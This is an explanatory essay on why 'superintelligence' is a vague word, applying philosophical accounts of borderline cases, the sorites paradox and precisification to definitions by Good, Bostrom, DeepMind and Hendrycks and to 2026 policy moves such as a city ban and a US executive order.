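# The Vagueness of "Superintelligence" and Its Use in Forecasts and Policy

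## What makes a word vague?

"Superintelligence" means artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. Definitions differ, but most include a phrase like "greatly exceeds", which doesn't specify how much is enough. Forecasters still predict when superintelligence will arrive, and politicians in several countries want to ban it. Critics often complain that both groups are wasting their time because nobody can say where superintelligence begins, which makes the word useless.

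In November 2026, the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, banned technology that autonomously improves itself and is "vastly outperforming any human" in measures of intelligence. In Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere* (2026), the law professor Fred Cate complained that the ordinance was like a rule against drugs that are "too strong" and asked, "How will we know?" Dave Rollo, the councilmember who wrote the ordinance, conceded that the city cannot enforce it for now because experts disagree about the threshold.

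Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, raises the same objection to the national bans that Senator Bernie Sanders wants in the United States and the MP Alex Sobel wants in Britain. He writes that no technical, scientific or legal definition determines when a model has achieved superintelligence. The word still has a meaning, which he gives in his next sentence as AI that surpasses the mental abilities of the smartest humans alive. His objection is that no clear line separates models that are superintelligent from models that aren't, and philosophers call words without such a line vague.

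### Borderline cases

Philosophers of language call a word vague if it has borderline cases. In a borderline case, the word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even when all the relevant facts are known.

The usual example is whether a man 1.80 m in height is tall. A man of 2.20 m is tall and a man of 1.50 m is not, but at 1.80 m competent speakers hesitate or disagree. Measuring him more precisely, at 1.8004 m for instance, doesn't settle the question. Measuring other people doesn't help either. In *Vagueness*, Mahtani (2018) imagines a university that has carefully measured every male undergraduate and listed the results in a table. Even with the whole table, nobody can say at which row the tall students stop.

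A word is vague only if it has borderline cases that no possible inquiry could settle. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, Roy Sorensen calls these "absolute" borderline cases and calls a case "relative" if some better test would settle it. He gives the example of a mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese. She can calculate his body mass index, his weight in kilograms divided by the square of his height in metres, and check whether it exceeds 30. If she is still in doubt, she can try a weight-for-height chart and then the ratio of fat to muscle. The boy is only a relative borderline case as long as some better test would settle the matter. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had absolute cases in mind in 1902 when he traced vagueness to the speaker's indeterminate habits of language rather than the listener's ignorance.

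Cate's "How will we know?" doesn't distinguish between the two. Cate may be asking for a test or for a dividing line. A good enough battery of tests could meet the first request, but no test score supplies a line, for the same reason that the laser didn't.

### Four other defects

Critics often call a word vague when something else is wrong with it. The difference matters because the other defects have other cures.

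An ambiguous word has two or more separate meanings. "Bank" can mean the side of a river or a place that keeps money, and a speaker who causes confusion can clear it up by saying which she meant. A speaker who calls the 1.80 m man tall can't do the same, because she probably had no exact height in mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she also can't make "child" literally mean "person under eighteen" just by intending it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science instead classes vagueness as a special form of ambiguity, in which the candidate meanings are close together ("taller than 185 cm", "taller than 186 cm") rather than far apart like the two meanings of "bat". Even under that classification, vagueness and ordinary ambiguity are easy to tell apart in practice.

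"Superintelligence" is now both ambiguous and vague. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" for federal agencies. The full text, in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in a federal statute, which is broad enough to cover a spam filter. (Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a definition closer to the capabilities that the order praises.) When Meta's chief AI officer wrote in November that "superintelligence is arriving", readers could have taken the word in either sense. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* explains that he meant self-improving AI that far surpasses the best human minds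 across virtually all domains, not what Trump's order means by the term. That explanation removes the ambiguity, but "far surpasses" is still vague.

Much of the trouble with "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks) also comes from ambiguity. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, complained in a 2026 essay that three people can use the term and believe they agree while one means OpenAI's o3 model with tools, another means an AI that could run civilization without humans, and the third means a conscious machine that works exactly like a brain. These people are talking about different things, not drawing the line at different points on the same scale, and they could find that out by asking each other.

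Generality is also different from vagueness. "Vehicle" covers cars, lorries and bicycles, so somebody who reports that a vehicle is blocking the road has left out a good deal. People do call such reports vague, meaning uninformative, but a word can be very general and have no borderline cases. "Prime number" covers infinitely many numbers, and every whole number either is one or isn't. Sorensen contrasts "thirty-something", which is general but precise because it covers anyone from thirty to thirty-nine, with "thirty-ish", which has no such limits. "Vehicle" happens to be vague as well as general, since people disagree with each other, and even with their own earlier answers, about whether an elevator is one. It is harmless that "superintelligence" might cover both a single giant model and a large team of cooperating programs, because that is only generality.

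Words like "tall" also depend on context. A toddler of 100 cm may be tall, while a grown man of 160 cm is not. The apparent contradiction disappears once the speaker names the comparison class, the group against which she is judging. But there are still borderline cases of "tall for a jockey", although critics of vague words sometimes expect a comparison class to remove them. Mahtani's table of undergraduates has borderline cases too, even though its comparison class is fixed from the start. Similarly, the Bloomington ordinance sets the comparison class with "any human" but doesn't define how much better "vastly" requires the machine to be.

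The last defect lies in our knowledge rather than in the word. Nobody knows how many stars the Milky Way contains, but there is a number, give or take a few collapsing gas clouds that astronomers might not agree to call stars yet. Mahtani gives a cleaner example. A basketball team has a minimum height, perhaps 183 or 184 cm, and a student who doesn't know it can ask the coach. Nobody has set a minimum height for "tall", so there is nobody to ask. Some philosophers dispute this contrast and hold that "tall" has an exact boundary that nobody can discover, but most people find this hard to believe.

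People can also mistake a gap in their knowledge for vagueness. Sorensen points out that anyone can find a snake's tail by tracing down from the end of the rib cage, even though the question of where the tail begins sounds unanswerable. Much of what people don't know about superintelligence can likewise be discovered. For example, nobody knows today whether next year's models will be able to run a laboratory unaided, but people will find out.

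### The scale and the word

With a good enough instrument, anyone can compare two men's heights to the millimetre. The word "tall" is vague, even though people apply it to the upper part of this precise scale. Confusing the word with the scale leads people to treat "tall" as precise or height as vague.

A word can be vague even when the scale it refers to is precise. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares "taller than 173 cm" with "tall". A listener who learns that Safia is taller than 173 cm can rule out every height up to 173 cm. A listener who learns only that Safia is tall can't rule out any height for certain, but shifts her expectations toward greater heights. Similarly, counting Mary's siblings settles whether she has 11 but may not settle whether she has many. Birth records give a person's age to the day, but a 16-year-old and a 50-year-old will still disagree about who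 is old.

A vague word does not make the facts it describes vague. A man of 1.85 m is taller than a man of 1.80 m, whether or not either of them is tall. Parents can measure a child's growth without deciding when he became tall. Similarly, someone who cannot say at what point an AI system would become superintelligent may still be able to tell that this year's system does more than last year's.

"Tall" is a simple case of vagueness because it depends on a single scale, height. Some vague words have no scale behind them. For example, no measurement could help settle whether an executioner who cuts one head off a two-headed man has decapitated him. Other words, such as "intelligent", have several scales behind them, and philosophers call these words multidimensional. "Intelligent" leaves open which abilities count and how to combine them into a single verdict. Two people can therefore agree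 about every test result of an AI system and still disagree about which tests matter, whereas once they agree about a man's height, they can disagree only about where "tall" begins. Anything that holds for "tall" therefore needs checking again before anyone applies it to "superintelligence".

### Tolerance and precisification

One reason nobody simply finds the line is that vague words seem to rule one out. A millimetre never seems to make the difference between tall and not tall. This apparent rule is called tolerance, and Mahtani states it for her undergraduates: whatever height you pick, if a student of that height is tall, then so is a student 0.1 cm shorter. Denying it seems to mean saying that somewhere in the table are two students a millimetre apart, one tall and the other not.

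But tolerance cannot be quite right as it stands. If a student of 200 cm is tall, and being one millimetre shorter never stops a tall student from being tall, then applying this rule a thousand times leads to the conclusion that a student of 100 cm is tall. This is the sorites argument, which the Greeks made about heaps of grain, and philosophers still disagree about where it goes wrong. AI progress invites the same reasoning, since one more correct answer on a test never seems to turn an ordinary system into a superintelligence.

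People could decide that "tall", for male undergraduates, means "at least 177.2 cm". Such a decision is a precisification of the word. A boundary at 177.3 cm would do as well, but one at 100 cm would not, because a male undergraduate of that height is obviously not tall. A precisification is admissible if it fits the clear cases and the word's logical links to other words, so that nobody counts as both tall and short, and any student taller than a tall one also counts as tall. *Vagueness* (Varzi, 2003) describes the popular account of vagueness, on which "bald" could mean having at most 10,000 hairs, or at most 9,999, and the word is vague because nothing in its use selects one of these meanings over the others.

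Every precisification of a vague word breaks tolerance, because it lets a millimetre or a hair decide whether the word applies. If asked why the line isn't one step further along, the person who drew it can only say that it had to go somewhere. According to Sorensen, that is a perfectly good answer, provided the person admits to departing from ordinary usage for a special purpose. Nobody can then demand a defence of the cut-off as the true one, but they can still ask whether it is simple, keeps most of the established usage, and is useful.

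Rollo has in effect proposed a precisification for Bloomington. He told Indiana Public Media that AI systems do a growing share of the work of training AI, and that superintelligence would appear when that share reaches essentially 100 percent. A useful feature of this proposal is that someone could try to measure the share, but it seems doubtful that the precisification is admissible. A mediocre system might do all the work of training an equally mediocre successor, and nobody would say that either one vastly outperforms any human.

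### No meaning, no forecast, no law

Critics have drawn three conclusions from the lack of a sharp boundary, but each requires more than the existence of borderline cases.

The most sweeping criticism is that the word has no meaning, or none worth having. Togelius (2025), in *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, calls AGI "undefinable and unlikely to ever be a useful concept". Critics of "superintelligence" also argue that a word without a definition has no use. To conclude from its vagueness that the word is meaningless, they must assume that a word means something only if somebody can say exactly where it stops applying. "Tall" fails that condition, and so does almost every word outside logic and mathematics.

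A narrower argument is that if nobody can say what would count as the arrival of superintelligence, then "a 30 percent chance by 2030" seems to refer to no event, and nobody will be able to check it in 2030. This tacitly assumes that an event needs a sharp boundary before it can have a probability or a forecaster can be scored on it. Toner makes a careful argument of this kind about AGI. She thinks that talk about when AGI will arrive is misleading, because serious people announced in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 that it had been achieved, while others still put it a decade or more away.

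Toner still accepts some fuzzy words. She keeps "superintelligence" as a useful way to point in a direction because, she argues, existing systems are well short of it. Her reasoning fits Varzi's observation that people speak vaguely because what they say is ordinarily true wherever one draws the line, so the vagueness doesn't matter. If so, a vague word causes trouble when actual cases fall in its borderline region. How long AI systems will stay clear of that region for "superintelligence" is uncertain, and Indiana Public Media already lists Cate among the experts who think AI has reached superintelligence.

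The third conclusion is that no law can use the word. If nobody can locate a ban's threshold, neither a developer nor a court can tell whether the developer is breaking it. Cate makes this objection, and it is part of Raus's, but it assumes that a legal rule must sort every possible case in advance. Rollo replies that enforcement was never really the point, and that hundreds of cities passing such bans would force lawmakers at higher levels to act. That may be a reason to pass the ordinance, but it does not answer the objection to its wording.

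## What is vague in the definition of superintelligence?

Most definitions of superintelligence go back to two sentences, written half a century apart. The first is from I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good used this definition to argue that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, since designing machines is an intellectual activity. Those machines could design even better ones, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

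Good never defined "far", and his argument didn't depend on a precise threshold, because a machine only slightly better than the best human engineers at designing machines might set off the same process. He also expected engineers to cross the borderline region quickly. If they could build a machine of ordinary human intellect, he thought it fairly probable that they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost.

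The definition that most people now quote comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) applies the word to any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...". Thirty pages later, he changes the wording to intellects that "greatly outperform the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains". Bostrom concedes that this second wording is vague, as the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) pointed out in a lecture.

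The two wordings also set different standards. The second is stricter because it replaces "humans" with "the best current human minds", but looser because it replaces "virtually all" with "many". An AI that beat everybody at half of all cognitive work might satisfy the second wording but would fail the first.

### Four phrases, four borderline regions

**"Greatly exceeds".** Chess has about the best scale of any intellectual activity, the Elo rating. If one player's rating is $d$ points above another's, the share of the points she can expect to win is

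$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

"Greatly" is vague in the same way as "tall", even when performance is measured on a precise scale. Under the Elo rating formula, a player who leads her opponent by 20 points has an expected score of about 53 percent. The figure rises to 64 percent for a lead of 100, 91 percent for 400 and 99 percent for 800. A player who leads by 800 greatly exceeds her opponent and one who leads by 20 doesn't, but the formula doesn't specify where between those leads "greatly" starts to apply.

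Most intellectual work has no single scale, and people can be better at it in several ways. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of discussion notes on Bostrom's book, gives the example of a better baker, who may bake a cake faster, bake more cakes or bake better ones. Bostrom likewise distinguishes speed superintelligence, which does what a human does but faster, from collective superintelligence, which combines many smaller intellects, and quality superintelligence, which can do things that humans can't do in practice. How much each kind of advantage helps depends on the task. Someone who thinks ten times faster will find a fact on the internet in about a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary searchers working in parallel will find it only a little sooner than one. Nobody knows how to multiply the quality of thinking by ten.

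The phrase "cognitive performance" is vague because some tasks are only partly cognitive. Proving a theorem clearly counts and lifting a piano clearly doesn't, but surgery, comic timing and comforting a grieving friend are harder to classify, since each mixes thought with physical skill or feeling. When Bostrom defined superintelligence in a 1998 paper, he included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, but few people would agree on a test of general wisdom. The word "performance" makes the definition more precise in one respect, because a machine can qualify by doing the work whether or not it is conscious.

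Bostrom's first wording compares AI with **"humans"** without specifying which ones. An AI could outperform the average adult at translation and still be worse than a skilled translator. Good's "any man however clever" is stricter, because the machine has to beat the cleverest person in each activity, who may be a different person each time. But this still compares the machine with individuals, and an AI that outperforms every chip designer may still do worse than a chip company that employs thousands of them.

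The definition also leaves unclear what tools the humans may use. Good predicted that until an ultraintelligent machine existed, people working closely with machines would perform the best intellectual feats. If mathematicians may use AI systems when competing against an AI, every improvement in AI also raises the standard that the AI has to beat. If they may use only pencil and paper, an AI can outperform them without outperforming any mathematician who has their usual tools.

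Bostrom's phrase "virtually all domains" allows exceptions without specifying how many. Good wrote "all", which no machine could satisfy literally, because careful play at noughts and crosses always ends in a draw, so a machine can't far surpass a competent adult at it. Whether an AI qualifies also depends on how people count domains. An AI that is hopeless with small children fails in one domain if the list has a single entry for childcare, but in a dozen if it has separate entries for tasks such as soothing a baby and teaching a five-year-old to read.

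The phrase does have clear cases. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes Bostrom's remark that bats interpret sonar better than people do and that calculators beat us at arithmetic. Neither bats nor calculators are close to superintelligent. Bostrom was interested in machines with enough general intelligence to substitute for humans "across the board".

Making one of these phrases precise leaves the other three as vague as before. A drafter might stipulate, for instance, that an AI "greatly exceeds" humans when judges who don't know which work is whose prefer the AI's to the best living specialist's 99 times out of 100, but she would still have to list the domains.

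### Several abilities and no agreed weights

Someone with a list of domains and a good test for each still has no rule for combining the scores. The technology writer Kevin Kelly complains that people treat intelligence like loudness, ranking every mind on a single scale. He thinks it is more like a symphony, whose instruments differ in pitch, melody and tempo as well as volume.

In an invented example, testers score three AI systems on five abilities, with 100 matching the best living human.

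| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 300 | 140 | 80 |
| Programming | 250 | 140 | 100 |
| Forecasting | 120 | 130 | 150 |
| Negotiation | 70 | 130 | 220 |
| Running a project | 60 | 130 | 200 |
| **Average with equal weights** | **160** | **134** | **150** |
| **Average weighted by use at work** | **118** | **132** | **174** |

People can rank these systems differently without making a mistake. With equal weights, A comes first and B last. An economist might object that far more paid work involves negotiating and running projects than doing mathematics, and might weight the five abilities at 10, 10, 20, 30 and 30 percent. C then wins easily and A comes last. Someone who takes "virtually all domains" seriously might compare each system's lowest score instead and put B first, because only B beats the best human at everything, although a lead of 30 or 40 percent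 may not be a great one.

Even before anyone applies weights, averaging scores across skills treats a point in mathematics as worth the same as a point in negotiation, and it's hard to see how anyone could check whether it is.

Some comparisons come out the same under any choice of weights. If system D scored 310, 260, 160, 230 and 210, it would beat A, B and C at every ability. A multidimensional word can therefore still have clear cases, and an AI that was far enough ahead at everything would be superintelligent under any weighting. Disagreement about weights enlarges the borderline region by adding systems that are far ahead at some things and behind at others.

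People already argue about AGI in this way. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes an essay in which four UC San Diego scholars distinguish breadth (the range of domains a system covers) from depth (how well it performs in them). They conclude that large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, are already AGI by reasonable standards. Someone who requires more depth can accept their evidence and still reject their conclusion.

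### The systems of late 2026

The most capable AI systems of 2026 look more like A than like B. Bostrom had noticed the beginnings of this pattern by 2014. According to notes from the *Superintelligence Reading Group*, he observed that tasks people thought intellectually demanding, such as board games, had turned out to be easy for AI, while tasks that seem easy to people, such as identifying objects, had proved hard.

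Mathematics is now the strongest example of superhuman performance. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, 2026). A few weeks later, a startup's research system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers, on the third day of a run (*The Quantum Insider*, *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, 2026).

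AI systems now forecast about as well as professionals. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (2026) compared a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from 20 in spring 2025.

Freelance work is harder for AI. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents projects that clients paid professionals to do, in fields such as architecture and video animation. Graders then judge whether the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. Anthropic (2026) reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 met that standard on 41.3 percent of the projects. The best agent's score was 2.5 percent when the index appeared in October 2025.

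The work these systems do clearly counts as "cognitive performance", since proofs, forecasts and building designs are all intellectual work. In parts of mathematics, their performance also "greatly exceeds" that of even the best specialists, who had failed for 35 years to prove the local smoothing conjecture. In forecasting it doesn't, because they have only matched human forecasters. On freelance projects, professionals still usually do better work.

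Although the definition is vague, it clearly excludes Claude Fable 5.2, provided that "humans" means people who are good at the work in question. The model loses to hired professionals on most of their jobs, so it fails the "virtually all domains" requirement on any ordinary reading.

The answer is less clear if "humans" means ordinary adults. Few of them could design a building or animate an advertisement to a professional standard on even one project in ten, let alone four. The best AI systems are far ahead of ordinary adults in a very large number of domains, and people could reasonably be unsure whether that amounts to virtually all. Some disagreement about whether superintelligence has already arrived may come from differences over which humans to compare AI with.

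No single system produced all these results. OpenAI's models proved one conjecture, a startup running an unreleased Anthropic model proved another, ten bots made the forecasts, and Claude Fable 5.2 did the freelance work. Bostrom's definition is about one intellect, but a list of the best results from the whole industry makes AI look broader than any one system has been shown to be.

### Attempts at a score

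Researchers have tried to replace these phrases with something measurable. There are many such phrases. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* reviews 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI.

The most mathematical attempt is by Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they describe intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they turn that description into a formula:

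$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, and $E$ is the set of all environments $\mu$ that a computer program could simulate and that give the agent observations and rewards. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in $\mu$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates $\mu$. The agent's intelligence, $\Upsilon(\pi)$, is the sum of its expected rewards in all these environments, with simpler environments given more weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one millionth. An environment in which the agent runs a hospital would take an enormously long program to generate, so on its own it would add almost nothing to the sum.

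This formula counts all domains and specifies how to weight them. But the weights depend on the choice of programming language, because the length of a program does. Jan Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that a perverse choice of language can change the results so drastically that they called the measure "entirely subjective". Nobody can compute $K$ in general, so nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. Even with exact scores, the formula would not specify how far above a human a superintelligence must score.

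*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, rates AI systems separately for performance and for generality. A system at Level 1, "emerging", is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. Level 2 requires at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, Level 3 the 90th and Level 4 the 99th. A system at Level 5, "superhuman", outperforms every human, and the paper defines artificial superintelligence as a general system at this level. It classes the 2023 version of ChatGPT as a general system at Level 1, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a narrow system at Level 5. Lord Tarassenko cited the scheme in the House of Lords in January 2026.

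The percentiles make "humans" and "exceeds" much more precise. "Greatly" drops out, because a system that beats the best human by any margin reaches Level 5. But a general system has to reach its level on "most" cognitive tasks from a wide range, and Morris and colleagues leave it to others to decide which tasks those are. They also don't settle who counts as a skilled adult. The 90th percentile of everyone who has ever written a program is a much lower standard than the 90th percentile of professional programmers.

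Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his colleagues supplied the missing list of tasks in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). The list covers ten domains, including mathematics, reading and writing, working memory and speed, and is based on a theory that psychologists use to design human intelligence tests. A system can earn up to 10 points in each domain, and its AGI score is the sum. A score of 100 percent means the system matches a well-educated adult. By this measure, GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories.

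The equal weights are a stipulation, like those in the first average in the table above. They let strength in one domain hide failure in another. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves point out that an AI that scores 90 percent could still have a kind of amnesia, if all 10 missing points were for long-term memory.

The score has a more basic limit as a measure of superintelligence, because it stops at the level of a well-educated adult. A system that proves a 35-year-old conjecture earns the same 10 points for mathematics as one that solves the test's school and university problems. Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence separately, in Bostrom's words, rather than extending the scale upward.

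### Other meanings of the word

All these definitions are attempts to describe roughly the same thing. Other people use "superintelligence" to mean something else, and this ambiguity is older than Trump's order.

Companies have used the term "superintelligence" loosely for years. In *What is AI superintelligence?*, Salim (2024) recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put superintelligence perhaps "a few thousand days" away, while his co-founder Ilya Sutskever left to raise a billion dollars for a startup. Sutskever named it Safe Superintelligence, after what he hopes to build. The startup that proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is called Physical Superintelligence. Neither name is a claim that the company has built a superintelligence.

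Company slogans cause more confusion because they use the word to describe products. In 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone, meaning an assistant that knows its users well and helps them reach their goals. Microsoft announced the same year that it was on the path to "medical superintelligence", after testing a system that diagnoses difficult cases. Under Bostrom's definition, a system that excels only at medicine is not a superintelligence, because a superintelligence must greatly outperform humans in nearly every domain. Microsoft's phrase makes sense only if "superintelligence" means superhuman skill at a particular task, and chess programs have had that since the 1990s.

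The US government has since added the broadest meaning. President Trump's Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", adopted what Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, calls an existing term of art. The order borrows a statutory definition that covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by humans, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence" And Signals Potential Federal Legislative Changes* (2026). This definition does not require any comparison with human ability. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*, the White House now applies the new name to systems that include a website where people can ask questions about government services. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay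 Clayton*, reports that Trump has put a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence. Its name uses the term in the same broad sense.

Trump wants this usage to spread beyond the government. In October he called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "THE ENEMY", and in November he announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, would soon make the new term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) notes that a binding rule would probably require formal rulemaking and might violate the constitutional right to free speech. Under such a rule, a company that used ordinary software to sort its invoices might have to tell investors that it relied on super intelligence.

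Even the executive order uses the term in two ways. Its definition covers all AI, but its statement of purpose, which the Hindustan Times prints in full, limits the new era to technologies that "far exceed what was envisioned" when the field was named in the 1950s. This standard is odd because it compares machines with old expectations rather than with people. Those expectations were also high, since the scientists who named the field proposed in 1955 that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence.

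Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had until 28 November to propose a new definition, but no proposal had become public by early December. He may still have submitted one, because proposals go to the president, and Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) notes that the order doesn't specify whether anyone else will see them. Only Congress can write the definition into statute. If Congress adopts one that follows the statement of purpose, the federal term will no longer cover every spam filter, but somebody will have to decide how far a system must exceed 1950s expectations.

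## How does the sorites argument apply to superintelligence?

The sorites argument, usually credited to the Greek philosopher Eubulides, is about 2,400 years old and takes its name from *soros*, the Greek word for a heap. According to an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox*, it began as a series of questions. Does one grain of wheat make a heap? Do two? Someone who keeps answering no ends up denying that a million grains make a heap, while someone who switches to yes has to explain why one more grain made the difference.

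Nobody knows what Eubulides wanted to prove with the sorites puzzle. The current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) says that the Sceptics used it to attack the Stoics' claims to knowledge, and that philosophers then mostly ignored it until the late nineteenth century. Some Marxists cited it as evidence that ordinary logic fails. Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, two founders of modern logic, thought logic didn't apply to vague words at all. Interest grew again once philosophers wanted a logic that covered everyday language.

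### A row of 1,001 systems

Applying the argument to superintelligence first requires a sorites series, which is a row of cases that meets three conditions. The cases must be ordered on a scale that determines whether the word applies, as the number of grains does for "heap". Neighbouring cases must differ so slightly that the word seems to apply to both or to neither. The word must also clearly apply at one end of the row and clearly not apply at the other.

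Suppose there is a list of 1,000 narrow intellectual tasks, such as translating a Dutch lease, pricing flood insurance or finding the error in a proof, and there are 1,001 AI systems, numbered from 0 to 1,000. System $n$ beats the best human experts by a wide margin on the first $n$ tasks on the list and does about as well as an average adult on the rest.

These details make both ends of the row clear cases. A system that performs like an average adult at everything clearly isn't a superintelligence. If system 0 instead matched the best experts at everything, people might hesitate to say the same of it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) argues that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks would already be a form of superintelligence.

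Somebody might also doubt whether system 1,000 qualifies, since a large organisation could still outperform it. If so, she can raise the standard for winning. Genewein and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, require a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. The experts get only the technology of 2010, so they can't win by building a superintelligence first. A system that beats such a group at all 1,000 tasks is a very clear case of superintelligence.

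### Three forms of the argument

The conditional form of the argument climbs the row one system at a time:

- System 0 is not superintelligent.
- If system 0 is not superintelligent, then system 1 is not superintelligent.
- If system 1 is not superintelligent, then system 2 is not superintelligent.
- The same holds for every later pair, up to: if system 999 is not superintelligent, then system 1,000 is not superintelligent.
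- Therefore, system 1,000 is not superintelligent.

Each of the thousand "if" premises looks true, since it would be strange to start calling a system superintelligent just because it learned to translate a Dutch lease. The logic looks just as safe, because it only infers "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P", though it does so a thousand times.

The inductive form replaces the thousand "if" premises with one general rule. If $S(n)$ means "system $n$ is superintelligent", the argument becomes

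$$\neg S(0), \qquad \forall n\,\bigl(\neg S(n) \rightarrow \neg S(n+1)\bigr), \qquad \text{therefore}\ \neg S(1000)$$

The symbol $\neg$ means "not", the arrow means "if ... then", and $\forall n$ means "for every $n$", here from 0 to 999. The general rule applies tolerance to superintelligence, so one more task never makes the difference between a system that is superintelligent and one that is not.

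Anyone who wants to keep system 1,000 as a clear case will be tempted to deny that rule. The line-drawing form shows what the denial costs:

$$\neg S(0), \qquad S(1000), \qquad \text{therefore}\ \exists n\,\bigl(\neg S(n) \wedge S(n+1)\bigr)$$

In words, some system in the row is not superintelligent although the next one is. This form of the argument doesn't use tolerance. Since system 1,000 is superintelligent, there must be a first superintelligent system in the row. It isn't system 0, so there is a system just before it, which is not superintelligent. If the first were system 731, system 730 would fall short of superintelligence by a single task, which might be the Dutch lease. Hardly anyone can believe this, yet it follows from the two clear cases alone. A competent speaker therefore seems required both to draw a line somewhere in the row and not to draw one.

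### Up and down the row

The argument also works in reverse. If a difference of one task is too small to make an ordinary system superintelligent, it is also too small to make a superintelligent system ordinary. System 1,000 is superintelligent, so system 999 is too, and so is system 998. Repeating this step down to system 0 implies that system 0 is superintelligent, although it wins at no task and has the abilities of an average adult.

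Tolerance implies that nothing in the row could count as superintelligent if the argument starts at the bottom, and that everything does if it starts at the top. A critic who runs the argument only upwards might conclude that the word is useless, but she has no better reason to start at the bottom than at the top. The contradictory results are a reason to doubt the tolerance rule. It produces the same contradiction for "heap", "bald" and "rich", so the fault is unlikely to lie in anything peculiar to "superintelligence".

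One can consistently accept the upward argument and reject the downward one. In 1979 the philosophers Peter Unger and Samuel Wheeler accepted that no number of grains makes a heap, and they rejected the downward argument's first premise, that some collection of grains is a heap. On their view nobody is bald or rich either. A critic who takes this position can say that system 1,000 is not superintelligent, but she must also give up most of her everyday vocabulary.

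### Other lists, other rows

The row of 1,001 systems has a convenient scale only because somebody fixed the list of tasks. A critic of attempts to ban superintelligence denies that anyone can objectively measure intelligence and compare it between machines and humans (Persuasion's *the misguided panic about superintelligence*). The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further and denies that general intelligence exists (Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*). She points out that abilities can trade off against each other. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but are poor at long-term planning.

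Superintelligence has no agreed scale, so each list of tasks gives its own sorites series. Suppose mathematicians and programmers draw up one list of 1,000 tasks, and people who run hospitals draw up another. Suppose also, for simplicity, that everybody regards 950 wins as clearly enough for superintelligence and 600 as clearly too few.

| | Wins on the mathematicians' list | Wins on the hospital list | Verdict |
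|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | 3 | 1 | Clearly not superintelligent |
| System P | 980 | 410 | Borderline |
| System Q | 1,000 | 1,000 | Clearly superintelligent |

System P would have been a clear case if the mathematicians' list were the only one. The hospital list makes it borderline, and a third list could make Q borderline too if Q did badly on it. Disagreement about lists, like disagreement about weights, therefore adds borderline cases. But a system that wins at everything on every reasonable list is still clearly superintelligent, and the calculator still clearly isn't.

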